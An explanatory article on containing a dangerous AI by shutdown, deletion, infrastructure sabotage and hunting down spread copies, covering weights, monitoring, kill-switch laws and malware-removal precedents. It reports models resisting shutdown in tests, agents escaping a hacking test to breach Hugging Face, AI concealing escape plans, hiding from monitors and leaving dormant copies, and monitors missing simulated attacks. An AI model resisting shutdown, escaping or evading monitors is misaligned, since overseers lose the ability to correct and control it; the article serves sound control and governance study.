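# Destroying AI code and infrastructure to contain an AI system: shutdown, flooding attacks and datacentre sabotage

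## What an AI system consists of and what destroying it would mean

Destroying the code of an AI system, or the infrastructure it runs on, is a proposed last resort for stopping a system that has become dangerous. Proposed methods include deleting its files, overloading it with traffic or data, cutting its electricity and wrecking its computers. Researchers discuss them chiefly as a response to a *rogue AI*, one that acts outside the control of its developers and users, though a state might also use them against a rival's AI project. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that research has dealt almost exclusively with preventing a loss of control, and that most work on how to respond to one appeared within the past year.

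Whether any of these methods would work depends first on what there is to destroy. An AI system consists of files and machines, which differ greatly in how easily someone can copy or replace them.

### The parts of an AI system

The central part of an AI system is its *model weights*, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A developer produces the weights in a *training run*, a long computation that gradually adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model to produce output is called *inference*. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), while running it takes only a few. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers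 can run the model without the developer's help.

The weights are very expensive to make but very cheap to copy. If an attacker destroys the only copy, the developer must pay for the whole training run again, whereas recovering from a second copy may take only an afternoon. There is usually more than one copy because, as Barnett points out, training itself produces them. Developers hold many instances of the weights on different chips, and they save *checkpoints*, copies from which an interrupted run can resume. A checkpoint from late in the run may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

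Ordinary software loads the weights, passes on users' requests and connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Engineers can copy or rewrite this code fairly easily. It matters mainly because it holds the passwords and permissions the system uses to act on the world. Revoking those can disable the system even if its weights remain intact.

A running copy starts when a computer loads the weights into memory and begins inference. A large company may run thousands of copies at once. Each is lost when its computer loses power, along with anything held only in memory, such as a half-finished task, but the operator can start another from the same weights file. It is therefore unclear what counts as "the system". *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, leaves open whether all copies of a model's weights amount to one agent or many, and cites tests in which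 some models resisted shutdown more when told that no other copy existed. The answer matters less to someone trying to prevent harm than to a court, because any surviving copy of the file can be used to start a new system with the same abilities.

The chips are the hardest part to replace. Barnett writes that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large *datacentres*, buildings or campuses of networked computers with their own power and cooling systems. A developer that lost one of the largest would struggle to find an equivalent. The few chips needed for inference would be easier to replace,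 and Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

The last two components are network links and electricity. A running copy stops without power and can't reach anyone without a network, but neither loss erases the file, because drives keep their contents when the power fails. Both return once someone repairs the line or finds another route. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: datacentres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. On this account, a system needs all five to function at global scale, but a subset could sustain it locally. Factories and robots are relevant to a system that has to maintain itself without people, since today's models rely on human staff for repairs and new parts.

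### A worked example: 1.05 trillion parameters

The French AI company Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, for its model Mistral Large 4. The company published the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so anyone can download a copy.

At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.05 terabytes (TB) and fits on a single drive. A network link of 10 gigabits per second moves the whole file in 14 minutes. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 23 hours.

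Running the model requires more hardware, because the weights must be held in the fast memory of the specialised chips that do the computing, called accelerators (usually GPUs). Eight accelerators with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB in total. The weights leave 78 GB of this, about 7 per cent, for the working data of all the requests in progress, so the model barely fits. Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters at each step, because it consists of many specialised sub-networks and runs only a few at a time. This saves computation but not memory, since the next step may need different sub-networks.

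Developers can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the size of the official 4-bit version as about 610 GB, and Mistral specifies four recent datacentre GPUs to run it. Others have produced cruder versions, the smallest at 233 GB, that fit in the memory of a top-end desktop computer. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses through the compression.

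| Storage format | Size | Time to copy at 10 Gbit/s | 141 GB accelerators needed to hold the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes per parameter | 2.1 TB | 28 minutes | 15 |
| 1 byte per parameter | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 8 |
| Official 4-bit version | about 610 GB | 8 minutes | 5 |
| 2-bit versions | 302–378 GB | 4–5 minutes | 3 |
| 1-bit version | 233 GB | 3 minutes | 2 |

According to Lautier, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips. Running it takes between four and eight chips, and storing it takes one drive. Attacks on hardware therefore have different effects from attacks on files. Destroying the 3,800 chips during training would have interrupted the run and delayed the next one until replacements arrived. Destroying them afterwards would not affect a finished copy in another building. Deleting the file would leave the chips ready to run any other copy, possibly within 15 minutes.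 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so attacking the developer's own files after that would serve no purpose.

The size of these models helps a defender by limiting where they can run. A computer virus takes up a few megabytes and can hide on almost any machine, whereas a terabyte-sized model needs more fast memory than nearly all phones and laptops have. A copy that isn't running can still be stored on any large drive. Compression weakens this limit, as the lower rows of the table suggest, and a smaller model may also be dangerous.

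### Three aims, three situations

Proposals for destroying an AI system tend to conflate aims that require different methods. The most modest aim is to stop the computation immediately. An operator's command or a power cut will do this, but only until someone turns the machines back on.

*Containment* means keeping the system from acting further or spreading, whether or not copies of it survive. Gruetzemacher accepts that the system may survive in a contained state during this phase, but wants the threat dealt with before anyone relaxes the measures, because lifting them too early restores the earlier conditions. Shutting down power or networks therefore gives people time to deal with the threat, but does more harm every hour it lasts.

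*Eradication* means removing every copy from which the system could be restarted. This is hard to do and may be harder to prove. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. A developer that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it to another state, and a developer that wanted to keep a copy could extract one more easily than any outside thief. A company that deletes a model for its own reasons does not have to convince a suspicious outsider. It can search its own storage, but it may still not know whether someone copied the weights earlier.

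A possible alternative to eradicating a model's files is to prevent anyone from running them, since weights that nobody can run do no harm. Restricting access to computers is plausible for training, which needs many chips that few sites have. For inference, Barnett expects that governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running the model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. He thinks never training such a model would be far less costly.

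How achievable each aim is depends on who is trying to stop which system. A company is best placed to stop its own system, because it knows where the machines are, has the passwords and needs no one's permission to enter the building. Stopping computation is routine for it. Eradication is at least conceivable if the weights have never left its control, though it must also find the backups it keeps in case of accidents.

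A state that wants to stop a rival's project has none of these advantages. It may know where the large datacentres are, because they are hard to hide, but not where the rival stores its checkpoints. Since the rival wants to continue, it will restore the system from a surviving copy as soon as it has working chips. Sabotage can realistically only delay the project, and some strategists have proposed that states deter one another by threatening sabotage.

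An AI system is hardest to stop once it has spread beyond its owner's machines. No single party then controls all the computers running it, and many of their owners may not know they are hosting it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes cases ranging from a system that has reached only a limited number of datacentres, which investigators can find and switch off, to one with many copies on consumer hardware, which could be effectively impossible to track down.

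### The "just unplug it" argument

The popular argument for destruction is much older than these distinctions. It holds that an AI is a computer system that people built, so people can turn it off if it misbehaves. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a magazine article, compares this idea to standard tech support advice, then discusses more drastic options that the research organisation RAND has examined, including shutting down parts of the internet. The argument is physically sound, since every running copy of an AI is on a machine that needs power.

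In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) included the off switch in a four-level defence scheme that borrows from the safety engineering of nuclear power plants. At the first level, designers make the system as safe as they can from within. At the second, they monitor its internal processes and install circuit breakers that halt it at the first sign that it is turning against its operators. The third level isolates the system from the outside world, and the fourth uses remote measures against a system that has already escaped. Turchin's list of ways to turn an AI off begins with a "safe mode" inside the program and includes a power supply that cuts out unless a human confirms every hour that all is well. It ends with physically destroying the computer and shutting down the internet and electricity worldwide.

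Turchin's case for so many layers is partly arithmetical. If about thirty independent measures each have a 90 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 30, or roughly 4 per cent. But this holds only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful for off switches. The timed power supply and the destruction of the computer both act on one machine, so a copy on another machine defeats both. Turchin says the scheme suits a single local system of around human level but would not hold a superintelligence or a distributed system, and that any containment will fail if people rely on it for long enough.

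One barrier in the scheme, the size of the AI, is weaker than it once seemed. Turchin reasoned that an AI of several petabytes could not easily leak over the internet connections of the time, while one of some gigabytes could. A single petabyte would take more than nine days to send over the 10-gigabit link in the example above, but the models companies have built are about a thousandth of that size.

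The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, it argues that datacentre owners are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, and that AI companies have found reasons to dismiss the warning signs they have seen. It adds that a smarter-than-human AI would conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, the AI might be running in another country's datacentre, or in a smaller form on stolen computers.

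These points do not all carry the same weight. The argument from owners' reluctance does not assume superintelligence, but it rests on how companies have behaved so far, which law or a bad enough scare could change. The argument from concealment applies only to a system that can plan an escape, hide the plan from people looking for it, and carry it out at the first attempt. The off switch would be nearly worthless against such a system, but it may work very well against a weaker one that makes mistakes early.

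*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off, without considering what an AI might want: how quickly it gains influence, how hard the danger is to perceive, its redundancy, how much people depend on it, its ability to defend itself, and its ability to replicate. Enough of any one of these can make a system very hard to stop, and engineers and customers ask for several of them. Redundancy, for instance, is ordinary good practice because it keeps a service running when a machine loses power.

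Unplugging an AI system works when its operators know which machines run it, notice the problem before a copy has left those machines, and are willing to act. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI that is confined to datacentres. Most commercial AI services today are confined in this way, so the off switch is still useful. It fails if the weights have already been stolen, published or copied elsewhere by the system itself, because the operator can then stop only its own copies.

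Shutdown can also fail when the location of every machine is known. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, consider an AI that has become part of power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where switching it off might itself do enormous damage. The people who depend on it would have reason to resist, and the forum post asks who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is. Turchin gives the example of Amazon's cloud, which only Amazon can turn off.

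## Shutdown and deletion by the company that runs the system

A company can stop its own AI system at several levels, from a single task to the stored weights. Each level covers only part of the system, and few involve destroying anything. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares AI with older technologies that people must be able to halt, such as escalators, chemical plants and railways. He considers AI *agents*, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, the hardest case. Developers, customers and cloud providers each control part of an agent, so stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

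### What the owner can stop

The smallest thing an operator can stop is one agent, which consists of a model and an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. Perez explains that when a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the message. An operator can therefore halt the agent by stopping the program, whatever the model produces. This prevents further steps but doesn't undo earlier ones, and tasks the agent has scheduled on other services may still run. In one of Perez's scenarios, a trading agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent prevents the next sale, but reversing the completed ones is slow, costly and incomplete. Restarting an agent is easy, although someone should first check what it left half done.

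An operator can also close a customer's account. The model then stops answering that customer until the account is reopened, but continues to serve everyone else. The customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, including any software it wrote. If the customer bought access through a cloud partner, the partner may have to close the account instead.

Revoking an agent's *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services, leaves the model running but unable to act through those services. Cutting its network connections similarly prevents it from acting on anything outside the machine. Credentials often come from someone other than the AI company, so a bank, for example, can cancel an agent's access to an account without asking the developer. But nobody can revoke a credential they don't know the agent has. Issuing new keys or reconnecting the network restores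 the agent's access.

Some companies now sell these controls as a package. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes Agent Kill Switch, a product of MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

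Stopping inference on a set of machines halts every copy of the model running on them. The developer can do this on its own servers, but a cloud partner or customer with a licensed copy has to stop that copy separately. All users lose the service, including those who had nothing to do with the problem. Engineers can restart the model from the stored weights.

A training run is easier to interrupt because it usually has no customers. When the developer's engineers stop the job, the weights stop changing. The run can resume from the last checkpoint, but any computation done after that checkpoint is lost. Stopping the run does not shut down versions that the developer has already released.

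Switching off the servers stops every program on them, so the operator doesn't need to know which one is at fault. It also interrupts unrelated work and erases any records held only in memory. If the company rents the machines, the cloud provider controls the power.

An abrupt shutdown can itself be dangerous. Perez gives the example of the 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters attending a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. Without the engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down the servers of an AI system that manages equipment could similarly leave that equipment in an unsafe state.

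The last level is deleting the weights, but a developer can delete only the copies it controls. Copies held by cloud partners or customers survive, as do models made by training the original further, which may keep most of its abilities. Reversing the deletion requires a new training run or a copy that the developer missed.

Perez reviews experiments in which some models resisted being shut down, though far less often in realistic scenarios than in contrived ones, and concludes that a shutdown must depend on controls the agent cannot alter. An agent can also comply with the wrong person. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who was using its owner's display name. A stop command must therefore be easy for the owner to issue but hard for outsiders.

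### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. It moved to contain them and announced the finding the next day. According to Perez, the test involved about 1,200 agents, of which 700 took part in the attack.

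OpenAI was running the test, so it presumably had most of the controls described above. It did not use them against the attack because it did not know that its agents were the attackers until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, but it could not shut down the agents themselves, which belonged to a company it had not identified.

The incident is therefore evidence about detection more than about shutdown. OpenAI did not try to use the controls during the attack, so how well they would have worked is unknown. The incident shows that an owner can have the means to stop a system and still leave it running for days.

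### Monitoring and automatic stops

OpenAI has since redesigned its emergency response. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

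The new rule pauses the system unless someone can justify continuing. This should work better than waiting for someone to decide to stop it, because people often carry on even when they have the authority and instructions to stop. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon a landing whenever the approach is unstable.

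Thirty minutes is still enough time to copy Mistral Large 4 about twice over a fast network link. That is a reason to automate shutdown in the most serious cases, although automatic shutdown will also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raises a false alarm. OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face attack deserves some caution, since it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack one has already studied than a new one.

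Anthropic tested its monitoring by running 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times each, and published the results in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, twelve only some of the time, and the other 20 never. An automatic stop that depended on such a monitor would not have been triggered by those 20. The attacks were specially designed tests, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary misbehaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separately spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

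FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display rogue* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches, while the company's co-founder Bill Gates calls them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. These positions are compatible. The Hugging Face incident supports Gates's case for monitoring, but operators still need some way to end an attack once monitoring detects it.

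### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The best statistical evidence comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He kept 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm, and found that in 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
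| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

AI systems are most commonly stopped by their owner's decision and least commonly by a built-in kill switch. In a typical case of an owner's decision, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts.

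In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Perez attributes 506 of these to a missing legal power and only 126 to missing technology. Among systems that act with little supervision, missing technology was the more common reason, accounting for 30 of 35 cases. However, 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, the kind of system that worries people most, so the record contains very little about them.

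These numbers have other weaknesses. Two language models classified the incidents, and they agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed in advance. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share considerably. The database mostly collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include cases where an operator quietly halted a system before it did harm. The figure of 80 per cent for how often stops fail to happen is therefore probably too high. The ranking of the five kinds of stop may be more reliable, although quiet technical cut-offs are especially likely to go unreported.

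### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company can also withdraw a model after releasing it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use, but it had added filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Perez, who gives the fullest legal account of the episode, cites press coverage that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

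The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company then trained a new filter to block the method and restored access in stages, finishing with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The shutdown was fast and complete because customers used the models through a service and did not hold the weights. It was also much broader than the order required, because the only control Anthropic could apply in time affected everyone. The shutdown was fully reversible because Anthropic kept the weights. It changed the filters around them and put the same model back into service. Deleting the model on 12 June would have destroyed Anthropic's most capable product over a fault that took less than three weeks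 to fix.

### Why companies suspend models and rarely delete them

As the June withdrawal suggests, the evidence for stopping a model is often disputed at first. This is one reason to prefer suspension, since a suspended model can return if the alarm turns out to be false or the fault minor.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. After an incident, investigators need the weights and logs to find out what went wrong and whether other models share the fault. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve both. Perez notes that China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services require providers to store the records when they restrict or stop a service over a major security threat.

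A shutdown also affects the people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about continuity among businesses. Under the bill, officials would consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Using an earlier version is possible only if the company has kept it, so a workable shutdown plan may require a developer to keep more copies.

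Companies have a commercial reason to store a model rather than delete it. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and a company that deletes one loses at least that investment, along with future revenue. A developer that doubts its model's safety can avoid this loss by keeping the weights offline in the hope of finding a fix. Storage is less reassuring than deletion, because someone could steal the model or later managers with different views could use it.

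Some companies have deleted models under legal pressure. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2024 the FTC obtained a court order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from its facial-recognition photographs and videos, and barring it from using the technology in its shops for five years. Perez points out that both orders relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied. An outsider can't easily check such a statement, partly because further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. Neither case concerned a system that might resist or escape, but both show that a regulator can, at least formally, extend a deletion order to derived models.

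A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer delete the model, because it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats limits on open release as essential to most plans for a halt.

### Legal powers to order a stop

The main argument for giving someone else the power to order a shutdown is that a company may be unwilling to stop a profitable system. Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. He also found that none of the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is therefore a practice that the company could drop.

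The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known halt requirement. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. A company using such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can operate the stop function. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as December 2027 and August 2028.

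Under a separate provision, Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korea and Vietnam have gone further in one respect, by letting public authorities order a running system to be halted. The table compares their laws with the European duty, a Chinese duty and the American bill.

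| Law | Who can order or carry out the stop | What it stops | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The company using the system | Use of a high-risk system | Reason to think it presents a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | The running system | Imminent harm to life or body; the recipient may refuse for good cause |
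| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The developer or provider, or a state agency | The running system | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Regulators | The service | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Inference, user access or the whole system | A "covered incident" has occurred |

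Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body supports it. He thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other country's. He finds no AI-specific law in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as halting the model's training, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would not have had to stop copies that others had downloaded, because those were outside their control. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

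The AI Kill Switch Act is the current federal proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to take four measures:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
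- shut the system down

None of the four mentions training runs or the deletion of weights. The bill applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four measures after determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

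Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a loss of control. Some of these can happen before anyone is harmed, so the power could be available in time to prevent harm. But the definition counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.

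That exception weakens the bill's rationale. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that agents that have broken out of a test are no longer in it, but the bill's text does not settle this. The June withdrawal concerned a way for users to get around a model's filters, and nobody claimed that the model had escaped control or caused the damage the bill requires. As drafted, the bill might not have authorised a shutdown in either case.

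On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. It has some Republican support beyond its co-sponsor. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky also favours requiring a kill switch, as an alternative to pausing AI development. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana objects to the government's role and wants the companies that own the models to control the switch, FOX 13 Seattle reports. This would avoid political misuse of the power, but it would leave the decision to the companies, which have the most to lose from a shutdown.

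A more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was introduced in September 2026. It would forbid training or modifying advanced systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also bar developers from deploying unreleased systems during the pause. The bill had not become law by November.

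### The missing power over servers, chips and electricity

The provisions for stopping AI in the laws Perez surveyed cover running systems, services, products on the market, and decisions to develop or deploy a model. None covers the servers, chips or electricity that a system needs, and Perez proposes an emergency power over this infrastructure.

The gap in laws written specifically about AI appears to be real, but it is smaller in practice than it sounds. A company ordered to stop a system may have to switch off servers to comply. The survey also leaves out general laws, which have produced some of the most effective stops. Commerce used export-control law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and American courts have authorised the takedown of network infrastructure behind botnets (groups of hijacked computers). Powers over the electricity supply also do not depend on a law about AI.

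No official seems to have a clearly assigned power to act quickly when the company running the system can't or won't obey. The official would then need to give orders to whoever owns the machines. The AI Kill Switch Act would not clearly give an official this power, because it covers companies that operate an AI system and sell access to it. It would probably not cover a cloud provider that only rented out the servers, or a small firm or private individual running a downloaded copy.

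## Removing copies that have spread to other machines

Once a model is running on machines its developer doesn't control, someone has to find each copy and remove it, often from a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. Some current models have copied themselves to other machines in controlled tests, but none is publicly known to have sustained a population of copies outside its owner's control. The best evidence about how such a clean-up would go therefore comes from malware, which police and security companies have long removed from other people's computers.

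### Why the last copies matter

Gruetzemacher calls the removal stage "threat neutralization". It must be complete before anyone lifts the containment measures, because surviving copies could spread again and may have learned from the first attempt. A system that expected to be contained could leave dormant copies on consumer devices, ready to restart once conditions returned to normal. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model running across many such devices would be extremely slow. That is only partly reassuring, because a slow copy might still move to better hardware.

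If several AI systems had set each other off in a feedback loop, without any of them trying to escape control, it might be enough to switch off the mechanism through which they interacted. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the affected systems in a "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. A system that is actively trying to survive is much harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher thinks such a system is most vulnerable for a short period just after it becomes independent, before it has set up redundant copies. Later, even fairly unsophisticated agents could be difficult to eradicate if they had spread widely enough across cloud servers and home devices.

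He thinks the only method certain to work is leaving some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment before reconnecting would be nearly as safe. He doubts anyone would do either unless the incident had already caused near-existential damage. In any lesser emergency, people would have to search for the copies.

### The chance of finding every copy

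Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and finding one does not change their chance of finding another. The chance of finding all *n* copies is then 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls quickly as the number of copies rises.

| Copies | Average number missed | Chance of finding all, at 99% per copy | Chance of finding all, at 99.9% per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
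| 100 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 37% |

The second column uses the 99 per cent rate. With 500 copies, the defenders would remove about 495 but almost certainly fail to eradicate the system. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 500, they would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of finding each one.

Searching twice would help a great deal if the second search were independent of the first. Each copy would then have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping both, and the chance of clearing all 500 would rise to 95 per cent. But a search usually misses a copy for a reason, such as the machine being switched off or in a country that refuses to cooperate, and a second search of the same kind will miss it again. A lack of independence can also help the defenders, for example if one fraudulent cloud account leads them to fifty copies at once.

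These figures assume that the number of copies stays the same during the search, which may not hold if running copies can make new ones. Let *c* be the daily rate at which each copy makes new ones and *r* the daily rate at which defenders remove each copy. Starting from *N* copies, there will be about *N*e^((*c*−*r*)*t*) after *t* days, so the number falls only if defenders remove copies faster than new ones are made (*r* > *c*).

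Suppose each copy produces another every ten days on average, and defenders remove each copy after an average of five days. A population of 500 would take about two months to fall to a single copy. If removal took 20 days on average, the population would double every two weeks. A single copy that the defenders overlooked could grow back to 500 in about two months.

Defenders have limited staff, so they may be able to remove only a fixed number of copies per day. If the number of copies grows by 10 per cent a day, a team that can remove 20 a day will reduce the total only while there are fewer than 200. Above 200, the copies increase faster than the team can remove them. This is a strong reason to act during the early period that Gruetzemacher describes, even if the evidence is incomplete.

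### Searching for the hardware

The growth formula leaves out the machines that the copies need. Copies of a model that requires several datacentre accelerators would stop multiplying when they ran out of suitable machines. Defenders could also search for those machines instead of the copies themselves.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* takes this approach, treating AI chips as the main point of intervention. It rates tracking chip shipments and monitoring datacentres as technically ready. It gives monitoring consumer computers its lowest rating, which means that the technology lacks even working prototypes. Ideally, consumer machines would be exempt from controls, but the paper says this may be impossible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or if dangerous AI needs little computing power.

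*Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an older post on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes between important and unimportant machines. It compares erasing an AI to a film studio trying to eliminate a pirated film. The studio may know where someone first shared the file, but not who has downloaded it since. Even wiping every computer on the planet might fail, the post argues, because hospitals have their own power supplies and people would restore old files from infected memory sticks. It therefore proposes watching only the computers that would be most useful to an AI. It counts about a million of these, treating each office or university network as a single device. Denying an AI the use of them would limit its growth without removing every copy. The proposal's biggest problem, according to the post, is trust, since whoever watched the networks would have enormous power over other people's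 data and computers.

Both proposals are much better at finding running copies than stored ones. A running copy of a large model occupies expensive chips, uses a noticeable amount of electricity and probably appears on somebody's bill. A copy stored on a drive does none of this, so a register of every AI chip in the world would not help anyone find it. Controlling the chips might stop anyone from running that copy, but only while the controls lasted.

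### What malware clean-ups have achieved

After finding a copy, defenders need legal authority or technical access to the machine, a way to remove the copy and keep it from returning, and a way to check that this worked. Operations to remove malware show how difficult each step can be.

French police and the FBI removed malware called PlugX from infected computers by gaining access to the server that controlled them. Mustang Panda, a hacking group backed by China, had installed PlugX on computers in many countries. According to Courthouse News, a French security company discovered the server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024. The police and the FBI then used the malware's own code to make it delete itself.

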